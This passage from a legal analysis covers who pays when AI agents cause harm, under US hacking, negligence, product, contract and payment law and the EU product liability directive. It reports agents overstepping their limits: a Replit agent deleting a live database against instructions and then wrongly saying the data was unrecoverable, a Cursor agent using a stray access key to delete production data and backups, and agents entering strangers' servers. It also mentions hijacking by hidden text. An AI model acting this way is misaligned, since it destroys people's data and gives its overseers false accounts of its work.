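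Treating an AI agent as a tool favors the deployer when the agent harms a stranger. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by an employee, and a tool cannot commit one. If an agent damages a stranger's server, the stranger must therefore show that the deployer itself did something wrong. The stranger would have an easier case if courts treated the agent as an employee, because an agent that breaks into a server to finish its assignment is still acting to serve its employer.

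In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin accept that AI programs have no intentions and that people and companies must bear the responsibility. They argue that the law should either attribute intentions to the program or judge its conduct by an outside standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done. In their view, replacing an employee with software should not reduce the care a company owes the public.

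A court following this proposal could decide the claim of the stranger with the damaged server by comparing the agent's conduct with that of a careful human technician. If the technician would have stopped at the login page, the deployer pays, even if the deployer set the agent up carefully. The proposal works less well where a human standard makes no sense, such as for an agent that sends thousands of requests a minute. Attributing intentions to software is also harder to defend under a criminal statute, because a conviction normally depends on what a person actually meant to do.

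### Air Canada's chatbot and Workday's screening software

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page that said the airline gave no such discount after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the discount.

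British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. According to the tribunal, Air Canada in effect argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

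The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada offered little evidence in its defense. The chatbot only gave information, so the tribunal did not have to consider what happens when software signs a contract or deletes a file. Still, the tribunal found the airline itself careless and did not need to classify the chatbot as an agent.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California, concerns the liability of the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley alleges that employers using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disabilities. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Federal discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. He alleged that employers had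 handed part of a traditional hiring task to Workday, whose software rejected some candidates and recommended others.

Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his claims about the software's unequal effects, which he could prove without showing intent. In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. In these early rulings, the court assumed that Mobley's allegations were true or applied a lenient test, so the rulings do not establish that the software discriminated.

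The agent in *Mobley* is the company Workday, not its software, so the case doesn't conflict with the rule that software is a tool. The case matters to suppliers of AI agents mainly because taking over a customer's decisions can make them liable alongside the customer. That reasoning depends on discrimination statutes that mention agents, so it may not apply when an AI agent deletes a database or places an unwanted order.

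### Amazon v. Perplexity

In both of those cases, someone objected to a statement or decision that a company's software had made about them. Amazon, by contrast, objected to an agent entering its store at all, even though the agent's users had asked it to. The agent is the optional Assistant in Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, and it can shop for the user.

According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not allowed to use the store. Perplexity declined to have the Assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon also alleges, according to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, that it blocked Comet by its digital fingerprint and that Perplexity then released an update to evade the block. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud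 and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute.

Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a website can shut out another company even if users have given that company their passwords. Power Ventures violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after a formal demand to stop.

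On March 9, 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a case. Chesney found that Amazon would probably show that the access was unauthorized, even if its customers had allowed it, but called the question close. Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) that the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect.

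On August 4 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The panel examined how Comet works to determine who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) emphasizes the panel's finding that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

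The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and the panel read "whoever" to mean a person or company. It considered the Assistant a tool, however advanced, and concluded that the user accessed Amazon's computers through it and that Perplexity did not access them.

The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* because that company's systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook's site, and because the earlier decision had mostly assumed that access had occurred and discussed whether it was permitted. Comet was closer to the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, which collected data already on the user's computer. The Assistant was more active than the extension but, like the extension, did not connect its maker's servers to the website.

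Two other points supported this reading. The same words in the CFAA apply to civil suits and criminal prosecutions, and courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Amazon's interpretation could also have made ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. California's statute defines access more broadly and covers causing a computer to process data (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). But it too applies only to a person who causes the access, so Amazon's claim under it failed for the same reason.

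The panel predicted only, on a limited record, that Amazon would probably lose its claims under these two statutes. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and expressly did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* concludes that a company might still be the one gaining access if it had more control over its agent, or if its servers communicated directly with the website. The decision offers much less protection to operators of the many agents that run entirely on a provider's servers.

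The panel also left Amazon free to regulate its customers through its terms of service, so users may face consequences under those terms. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), asks what the ruling means for users and expects expensive disputes over how much a provider can do before the law treats it as the actor. A contract claim can succeed even when a hacking claim fails. Ropes & Gray note that the Ninth Circuit protected the data company hiQ from a CFAA claim for collecting public LinkedIn profiles, but that LinkedIn later obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

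On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (Yona, 2026). The court rejected Amazon's latest request on September 10 and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. The panel's reasoning depended on how those servers communicate, so a different factual record could change the result. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also blocked Meta's agent, Muse, with a notice that Muse's access broke terms Amazon's customers had agreed to.

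### When nobody meant to break in

Comet's users meant to visit Amazon, but in the 2026 intrusions, agents working on other tasks entered computers that no human had told them to enter. The CFAA is hard to apply to such cases because each of its relevant offenses requires that someone acted intentionally.

| CFAA offense | What the person must intend or know | What the person must cause |
|---|---|---|
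| Obtaining information, § 1030(a)(2) | Intentional access without permission or beyond it | Obtaining information; no intent to harm needed |
| Sending harmful code or commands, § 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowing transmission | Intentional damage |
| Reckless damage, § 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without permission | Damage through recklessness |
| Damage and loss, § 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without permission | Damage and loss, even by accident |

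Recklessness means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. A deployer that releases a poorly tested agent on the internet may well be reckless, but under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must be intentional. After the Perplexity ruling, a victim can't meet that requirement by attributing intent to the software, because the software is not a person.

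The closest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he had expected and crashed computers across the early internet. An appeals court upheld his conviction under an earlier version of the CFAA because he had meant the program to enter computers without permission, even if he had not meant to damage them. A company that asks an agent to fix a bug or pass a test does not intend it to enter computers without permission. *Morris* would apply more naturally if someone told an agent to break into one company's system and the agent then spread to others.

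If a deployer's engineer sees that an agent has entered a stranger's server and lets it continue, a court could treat the later access as intentional. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only when a person believed that something was very likely true and took active steps to avoid confirming it. Merely leaving logs unread would probably not qualify. A company that checks its logs therefore risks more under the CFAA than one that never looks, unless it stops the agent as soon as it finds a problem.

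Victims also have to show that the agent lacked permission. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who may use a computer exceeds authorized access by entering files or databases that are off limits, but not by using permitted information for a bad purpose. An agent that guesses a password clearly gets past a barrier. Lack of permission is harder to show when a service requires no login, because hiQ won its CFAA ruling on the ground that the data it collected was public. The owner can reply that leaving a database open by mistake is different from publishing it.

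Even a victim who proves a CFAA violation faces limits on a civil claim. The victim must usually show losses of at least $5,000 within a year and can recover only economic damages. These can include the cost of investigating the intrusion and restoring data, as well as business lost during an outage. The victim generally has two years to sue. Congress also barred CFAA suits over negligent software design, which many victims would blame when an agent strayed from its task.

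### Proving that the deployer was careless

A victim who sues for negligence must prove that the deployer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. The victim does not have to prove that anyone intended the intrusion.

American courts sometimes judge reasonable care using a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which follows the same logic as Shavell's model. A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a company could stop its agent from contacting unrelated outside systems for $2,000 a year, and this would cut the yearly chance of a $200,000 intrusion from 3% to 1%. The restriction would prevent $4,000 of expected harm a year, so leaving it out would be careless.

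A victim will rarely have such exact figures and would more likely rely on an expert who compares the deployer's precautions with those of similar companies. These precautions might include narrow permissions, isolated test environments, alerts and a way to stop the agent quickly. Even if a deployer follows common practice, a court could find that practice careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners responsible for failing to carry working radios, even though few owners supplied them.

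The victim must also show that the harm was foreseeable. Each published incident makes this easier, because once agents have been reported looking for weak passwords, a deployer can't credibly say that nobody expected it. The victim doesn't have to show that the deployer could have predicted the exact route the agent took.

Without the agent's trace, the victim may be unable to show which precaution failed. Once a lawsuit is under way, American courts can order a deployer to hand over relevant records, but the victim must first know whom to sue and allege enough facts to survive an early motion to dismiss. Courts sometimes let a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself, as when a barrel falls from a warehouse window. A deployer would answer that agents can exceed their authority even when carefully managed. The frequent oversteps that Zhang and colleagues measured partly support this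 argument, but they could also persuade a court that giving such agents broad access was careless.

The type of loss may be a larger obstacle. Many American courts do not allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income lost to a huge gas leak, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. A claim over an intrusion that costs its victim $80,000 in investigators' fees and lost sales could meet the same objection. If the agent also deleted data, the victim could claim property damage, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

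Victims might also sue for trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone's movable property and can include computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court limited the claim to cases where the computer was damaged or its operation was disrupted. The claim also generally requires an intentional act, so, like the CFAA, it is hard to apply when nobody ordered the intrusion.

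### What California's AB 316 changes

A California law, Assembly Bill 316, took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The law would rule out the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada. It covers both developers and users, so neither can escape liability by arguing that the model acted on its own. The law does not itself make anyone liable, and defendants can still present other defenses, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A deployer can argue, for example, that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the agent did. Courts will have to separate this defense from the barred one, but when an agent has done something new, the facts behind the two will be nearly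 identical.

AB 316 also does not remove the CFAA's requirement that the plaintiff prove intent. A defendant can argue that intent is missing without relying on a special AI defense, and a state law could not change the elements of a federal offense in any case. AB 316 helps more in a negligence case because the victim needs to show only carelessness, but the usual limits on recovering financial losses still apply.

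Utah adopted a narrower rule in 2024. Under its consumer protection laws, a company can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement or committed the unlawful act. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, instead requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain serious safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million. The fines go to the state, so a company whose server an agent has damaged still needs a separate legal claim to recover its losses.

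After the Perplexity ruling, Ropes & Gray described growing interest in federal and state legislation on AI agents and listed a possible CFAA update among the open questions. Congress could close the gap by making deployers liable for reckless or careless access through an agent. Limiting this liability to civil claims would avoid making careless users criminals, which was one of the Ninth Circuit's main concerns.

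### Who pays under current law

When an agent misuses access that its deployer gave it, the deployer usually bears the loss. If the agent deletes the deployer's own files, the deployer has no claim against anyone else unless the supplier's contract or product liability law provides one. If the agent places an unwanted order, the deployer will probably owe the seller unless the seller had reason to notice the mistake. If the agent destroys a customer's data, the customer is better placed than a stranger because it can rely on its contract with the deployer as well as on negligence.

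The victim of an intrusion may well have to cover its own losses. To recover them, it must prove that a company whose records it has not seen was careless, and then persuade a court that negligence law covers this kind of loss. Its chances improve if the deployer knew of the intrusion and let it continue. When a model provider runs the agent itself, as in the 2026 intrusions, it is also the deployer, so it can't blame a customer. It also can't rely on the Perplexity ruling's main point if its own servers contacted the victim's.

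When an agent is hijacked, the attacker has acted intentionally and is clearly liable under the CFAA. But an outsider harmed by the agent will usually have to seek compensation from the deployer, who may argue that the attacker's crime caused the harm. That argument is weak if the attack was foreseeable, and government tests had already shown in January 2025 how easily hidden text could redirect an agent. The law is less settled on whether orders placed by a hijacked agent bind the deployer. A seller would argue that the order came through the deployer's tool and account, while the deployer would compare it to a forged signature, which normally does not bind the person whose name was forged.

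## Product liability, contracts and payment rules: which losses can be recovered

A victim who cannot prove that the deployer was careless may still have a claim against the agent's supplier. Product liability makes commercial sellers pay for harm from defective products, sometimes even if they took every reasonable precaution. But it mainly covers injuries and damaged property, while the harm from an agent used at work is mostly lost money or business data.

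### When an agent that usually obeys is defective

In American law, a product can be defective in its manufacture, its design or its warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle. A design defect affects every unit. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous.

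Suppose the supplier of the hotel's purchasing agent could have added a separate program that blocks any order over the budget. It would cost $50 a year per hotel and prevent $720 of expected losses. A lawyer could argue persuasively that the agent is defective without it. The lawyer would have a much harder time arguing that the supplier should have used a model that never ignores a budget, because nobody sells one. So claims will probably focus on the software around the model, where practical alternatives are easier to find.

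An agent with a good record can still be defective. Brakes that fail once in 10,000 stops are defective if a cheap part would have prevented the failures. Zhang and colleagues ran the same models under three kinds of agent software, and a victim could use such a comparison to show that a safer design existed.

This test weighs costs against risks much as negligence does, so "strict" liability for a design helps victims less than its name suggests. Some states, including California, also let a victim argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Courts can sometimes infer a defect from the failure itself, as they can with carelessness. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court may reasonably find fault without examining the car's data.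 An agent that deletes a live database during a freeze on changes is a similar case, but one that misreads an ambiguous instruction is not, because a person might have misread it too.

Manufacturing defects are easier for victims to prove than design defects, because victims need not propose a better design. But every customer normally gets the same model, so there is rarely a faulty copy to compare with a sound one. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, so that the supplier would pay even if it had been careful. A supplier could object that deciding what data is adequate is a design choice, and that the victim would therefore still have to propose a better design.

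A supplier can also be liable for failing to warn of a foreseeable risk. Most AI products already carry a general notice to check the output, but that is of little use to a deployer who needs to know that the agent may treat "continue" as permission to install software. Under the Restatement, a warning does not excuse a supplier that could reasonably have removed the danger.

### American rulings on AI software as a product

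Product liability law developed around physical goods, and American courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that a chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her product liability claims, though at that stage the court had to assume that her allegations were true. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbot expressed. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

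*Benavides v. Tesla* did reach a jury. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using its Autopilot software on roads it was not designed for, and should have given them better warnings. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the blame for a fatal crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, even though Autopilot usually worked and the driver had been reaching for a phone. The verdict gives less guidance on whether software alone is a product, because Tesla had sold the software as part of a car.

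Axios reports that about a dozen suits allege that OpenAI's ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that, under current law, courts probably won't hold AI makers strictly liable if the courts consider AI socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. *Garcia* and *Benavides* each involved a death, so neither helps a company recover money that its agent wasted.

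### Who is liable under the new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* on liability for defective products (2024) removes the doubt about whether software is a product by including it in the definition. Under its recitals, this holds whether the customer installs the software or uses it over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand.

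The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer that built it into the product. If an application developer builds an agent on another company's model and a defect in the model causes the harm, the victim can claim the full amount from either company. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative. Software that volunteers give away outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial agent is liable for its defects.

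A deployer that merely uses an agent is not a manufacturer, but it becomes one if it develops an agent for its own use, or substantially modifies someone else's agent and then puts it into service. Adding a payment tool to an agent that could previously only draft emails might count as a substantial modification, since it changes the agent's purpose and creates a new danger. For other deployers, liability still depends mostly on national negligence law.

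In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion directive on AI liability that would have made such negligence claims easier to prove. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the center-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

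Manufacturers of ordinary goods can avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. The directive does not allow this defense when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, as nearly every company that runs an agent on its own servers can. The manufacturer is therefore responsible if an update makes a previously safe agent unsafe.

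A manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. For AI, the recitals weigh against this defense, because they hold a manufacturer responsible if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior. Courts will have to reconcile the defense with the recitals. The defense will probably weaken as researchers publish more failures, since it depends on what anyone could have known, not on what the manufacturer knew.

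A court cannot reduce a manufacturer's liability just because a third party also contributed to the damage. If an attacker hijacks a defective agent with a command hidden in an email, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount. The court can reduce the award if the victim was careless.

### Proving the defect

Under the directive, the victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but several rules make this easier. If the victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the defendant to compile new documents and present them in an understandable form. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

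The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the court finds a defect, it presumes that the defect caused the damage when the damage is typical of that defect. When a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim need only show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage, and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

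A parent whose agent deleted ten years of family photos when asked to remove duplicates could show the court the request and the empty folder, then ask it to order the supplier to hand over the agent's trace. If the supplier refuses, the court presumes a defect, and lost files are a typical result of a defect that makes an agent delete too much, so the supplier would have to prove otherwise.

The outcome is less certain if the supplier kept no record of what the agent did, because a company can disclose only the evidence it has. According to the recitals, the court should presume a defect if a product lacks a logging function that the law requires. The AI Act requires one for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but most office agents fall outside that category. Their suppliers can keep few records without triggering this presumption, and the victim then has to argue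 for a presumption on other grounds, either that the malfunction was obvious or that the defect is too difficult to prove.

### Which countries have adopted it

The directive applies to products first placed on the EU market or put into use there after December 8, 2026. A correction published in May moved the start forward by one day. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but an existing agent can count as a new product if a major update or its own continued learning changes it enough.

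A directive binds governments, and victims generally can't enforce it against a private company until their country has passed a matching law. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven more had taken early steps, and Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on December 4 (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

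The directive requires countries to adopt nearly identical rules, but some differences matter for AI. Finland excludes the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also drafted a looser version of the test for excessive difficulty, and Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows that.

### Which losses count

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a company cannot recover its own losses. A person can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data. Lost income counts if it follows from one of these. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't count by themselves, although a victim may be able to claim for them under other laws.

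The directive also excludes property that its owner uses only for work. For data, the recitals exclude anything a person uses even partly for work. If an agent ruins a laptop that a freelance designer uses for both work and family, the designer can claim for the laptop but not for files used for both. Losing files may not count as a financial loss if a free backup exists.

American law produces a similar result through the economic loss rule. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a maritime case about faulty ship turbines, the Supreme Court held that a commercial buyer has no product liability claim when a product damages only itself. The buyer can protect itself by negotiating a warranty or a lower price in the contract. Most states apply some version of this rule. Because of this rule and the limits on financial claims between strangers, most businesses harmed by an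 agent can recover little through product liability.

The table assumes that the victim can prove a defect.

| Loss | EU directive | US product liability |
|---|---|---|
| An agent controlling a machine injures a person | Yes | Yes |
| An agent deletes a person's only copies of family photos | Yes | Uncertain, because courts disagree on whether data is property |
| An agent deletes its deployer's customer database | No | Uncertain, and often a matter for the contract |
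| An agent orders 200 surplus chairs | No | Usually no |
| An agent breaks into a company's server, and the company pays investigators | No | Usually no |

If a defective agent breaks into a company's server and destroys an individual's private files there, that person can sue the agent's supplier under the directive, even though the company can't.

Herbosch notes that writing on AI liability is mostly about physical harm, although few uses of AI involve it. For losses at work, the contract between the deployer and its supplier usually matters more than product liability.

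### A $2 million loss and a $60,000 cap

Software contracts usually limit what the supplier owes. Under a warranty disclaimer, the customer accepts the service "as is", without a promise that it will work correctly. Another clause excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. A cap then limits liability for other losses, often to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months.

The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 contained all three. Salesforce, which sells AI customer service agents, has long capped its liability at 12 months' fees in its main agreement. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap, especially for leaks of confidential data.

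Suppose a wholesaler pays $5,000 a month for an agent. The wholesaler tells it to remove duplicate records, but it deletes the live order database and its backups. Rebuilding the data costs $500,000, and the wholesaler loses $1.5 million in profit while it cannot ship. The exclusion of lost profits reduces the $2 million claim to $500,000, and the cap then reduces it to $60,000. The wholesaler can recover at most 3% of its loss, and only if it shows that the supplier broke the contract despite the disclaimer. If the agent had done this after two months of service, the cap would have been $10,000.

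The cap also limits what the supplier gains by making the agent safer. If the yearly chance of this loss is 1% and a better design would halve it, the design prevents $10,000 of expected harm per customer but saves the supplier only $300 in expected liability. The supplier has a reason to spend more than $300 only if customers favor safer agents when they buy.

Caps can still make sense. The wholesaler has $1,940,000 at stake, which gives it a strong reason to restrict the agent's access and keep backups where the agent cannot reach them. Doing both may cost the wholesaler less than it would cost the supplier to make the model reliable. Without the cap and the exclusion of lost profits, the supplier's expected liability would rise from $600 to $20,000 a year, and it would probably raise its $60,000 fee by about a third. A wholesaler with good backups might prefer the lower fee. But that bargain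 works only if customers can judge how often agents go wrong, and few have the data.

Suppose the agent instead destroys $2 million of a stranger's property. The cap does not bind the stranger, who never agreed to it. If the stranger sues the wholesaler and wins, the wholesaler pays $2 million and can recover at most $60,000 from the supplier. If the stranger sues the supplier, the wholesaler may still have to pay under an indemnity, a promise to cover the supplier's losses.

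Customers often indemnify suppliers against claims arising from the customer's own data and applications, and contracts often exempt indemnities from the liability cap. OpenAI and Anthropic promised in their 2025 terms to defend business customers against claims that their services infringe intellectual property, but made no comparable promise about unauthorized actions.

American courts generally enforce liability caps in contracts between businesses, with exceptions for serious misconduct. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for willful injury. This exception rarely helps a customer when an AI agent takes an unauthorized action, because the supplier did not intend the harm.

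Under the new directive, European suppliers cannot use a contract to reduce what they owe an injured person, but they can use contracts to divide the cost among themselves. For example, a manufacturer can agree to waive its right to recover any of the money from a small software company whose component it uses. Reed Smith therefore advises companies to review their indemnities and insurance.

### Purchases the customer did not want

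Most people who let an agent shop for them will never negotiate a contract, but American payment law gives them some protection, depending on how they pay. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card purchases. Under the rule, as reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer makes it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or login to, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer use the account.

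Suppose a shopper gives an agent a debit card and tells it to spend at most $100 on headphones, and it buys a $900 pair. The transfer probably doesn't count as unauthorized, because the shopper either gave the agent the card, if the agent counts as a person, or made the payment, if it is only a tool. The official commentary on the regulation already makes consumers fully liable when a relative or co-worker exceeds their permission to use the card. The shopper's best chance of recovering the money is to return the headphones under the shop's returns policy.

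A victim of theft, even a careless one, has much more protection than the careful shopper has against the agent. Under the *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a transfer is unauthorized if a thief used a stolen login or tricked the consumer into revealing it. The consumer's share is then at most $50 or $500 if the consumer reports the problem in time. Carelessness, such as writing a PIN on a debit card, does not increase it.

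The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks may still have to cover losses from agents' mistakes, because Regulation E also requires banks to correct "incorrect" transfers. That argument seems weaker in the headphones example, since the bank sent exactly the amount the agent requested.

Credit cards offer somewhat more protection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014), use of a card is unauthorized if the user has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit. The cardholder then owes at most $50. This limit also covers business cards, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*, so it could apply to the hotel. But a hotel that gave its agent the card number has probably given it apparent authority. In *DBI Architects v. American Express* (2004), a federal appeals court held that a firm had created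 such authority by repeatedly paying an employee's charges without checking its statements. A deployer that never reviews its agent's spending risks losing the $50 limit in the same way.

A hijacked agent is a harder case. The shopper would compare the attacker to a thief, and the bank would answer that the shopper gave the agent access. 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, reports that Citi's terms now treat everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent. Consumers cannot waive their rights under the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so a court may refuse to enforce that term where a transfer was legally unauthorized. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining whether banks are unfairly holding customers liable.

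*‘You don’t want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reported in October that JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents from logging in to accounts or acting on them. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America is limiting access until it has worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorizes. The banks have also raised the concern with regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

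Card networks have their own procedures, called chargebacks, for reversing payments. The usual grounds include fraud, goods that never arrived and goods that did not match their description. None of these applies when an agent orders the wrong headphones from an honest shop. Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?* credits American Express with setting a precedent on liability for agents' purchases, and recommends new dispute categories that divide responsibility among the user, the agent's provider and the merchant.

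Visa and Mastercard announced programs in 2025 that let a recognized agent pay with a digital token instead of the card number. The shopper can attach limits to the token, which could block a $900 purchase or at least prove that it broke the shopper's instructions. Without such a record, a bank may see what the agent spent without knowing what the shopper allowed. Panelists discussed this problem in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), where a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That would give the company best able to redesign the agent a reason to do so, but someone would still have to establish what the instructions were.

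## Incidents so far: who was harmed, who found out and who paid

In most of the few public cases where agents exceeded their permission, the victim bore its own loss. As of early October 2026, no settlement, fine or insurance payment over the summer's intrusions appears to have become public.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The agent then reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and offered a refund, and Replit began separating its customers' test databases from their live ones.

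Lemkin lost mostly time, so a refund may have been fair. But a refund depends on what the customer paid, so it would have been just as large if the agent had destroyed the data permanently.

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, came closer to a permanent loss in April 2026. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent in Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. The most recent other copy was three months old. Rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, so Crane helped them rebuild reservations from payment records and emails. Railway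 later recovered the data.

It was clear which agent was responsible, but it is much harder to say whose mistake it was. PocketOS had left a powerful key where the agent could read it. Anthropic's model issued the deletion command, and Cursor's safeguards didn't stop it. Railway accepted the command without asking for confirmation and kept the backups in the same place as the data. A rental company that lost a day's business would probably have a contract only with PocketOS, and if PocketOS paid, the liability caps in its suppliers' terms could limit how much it recovered from them.

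### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

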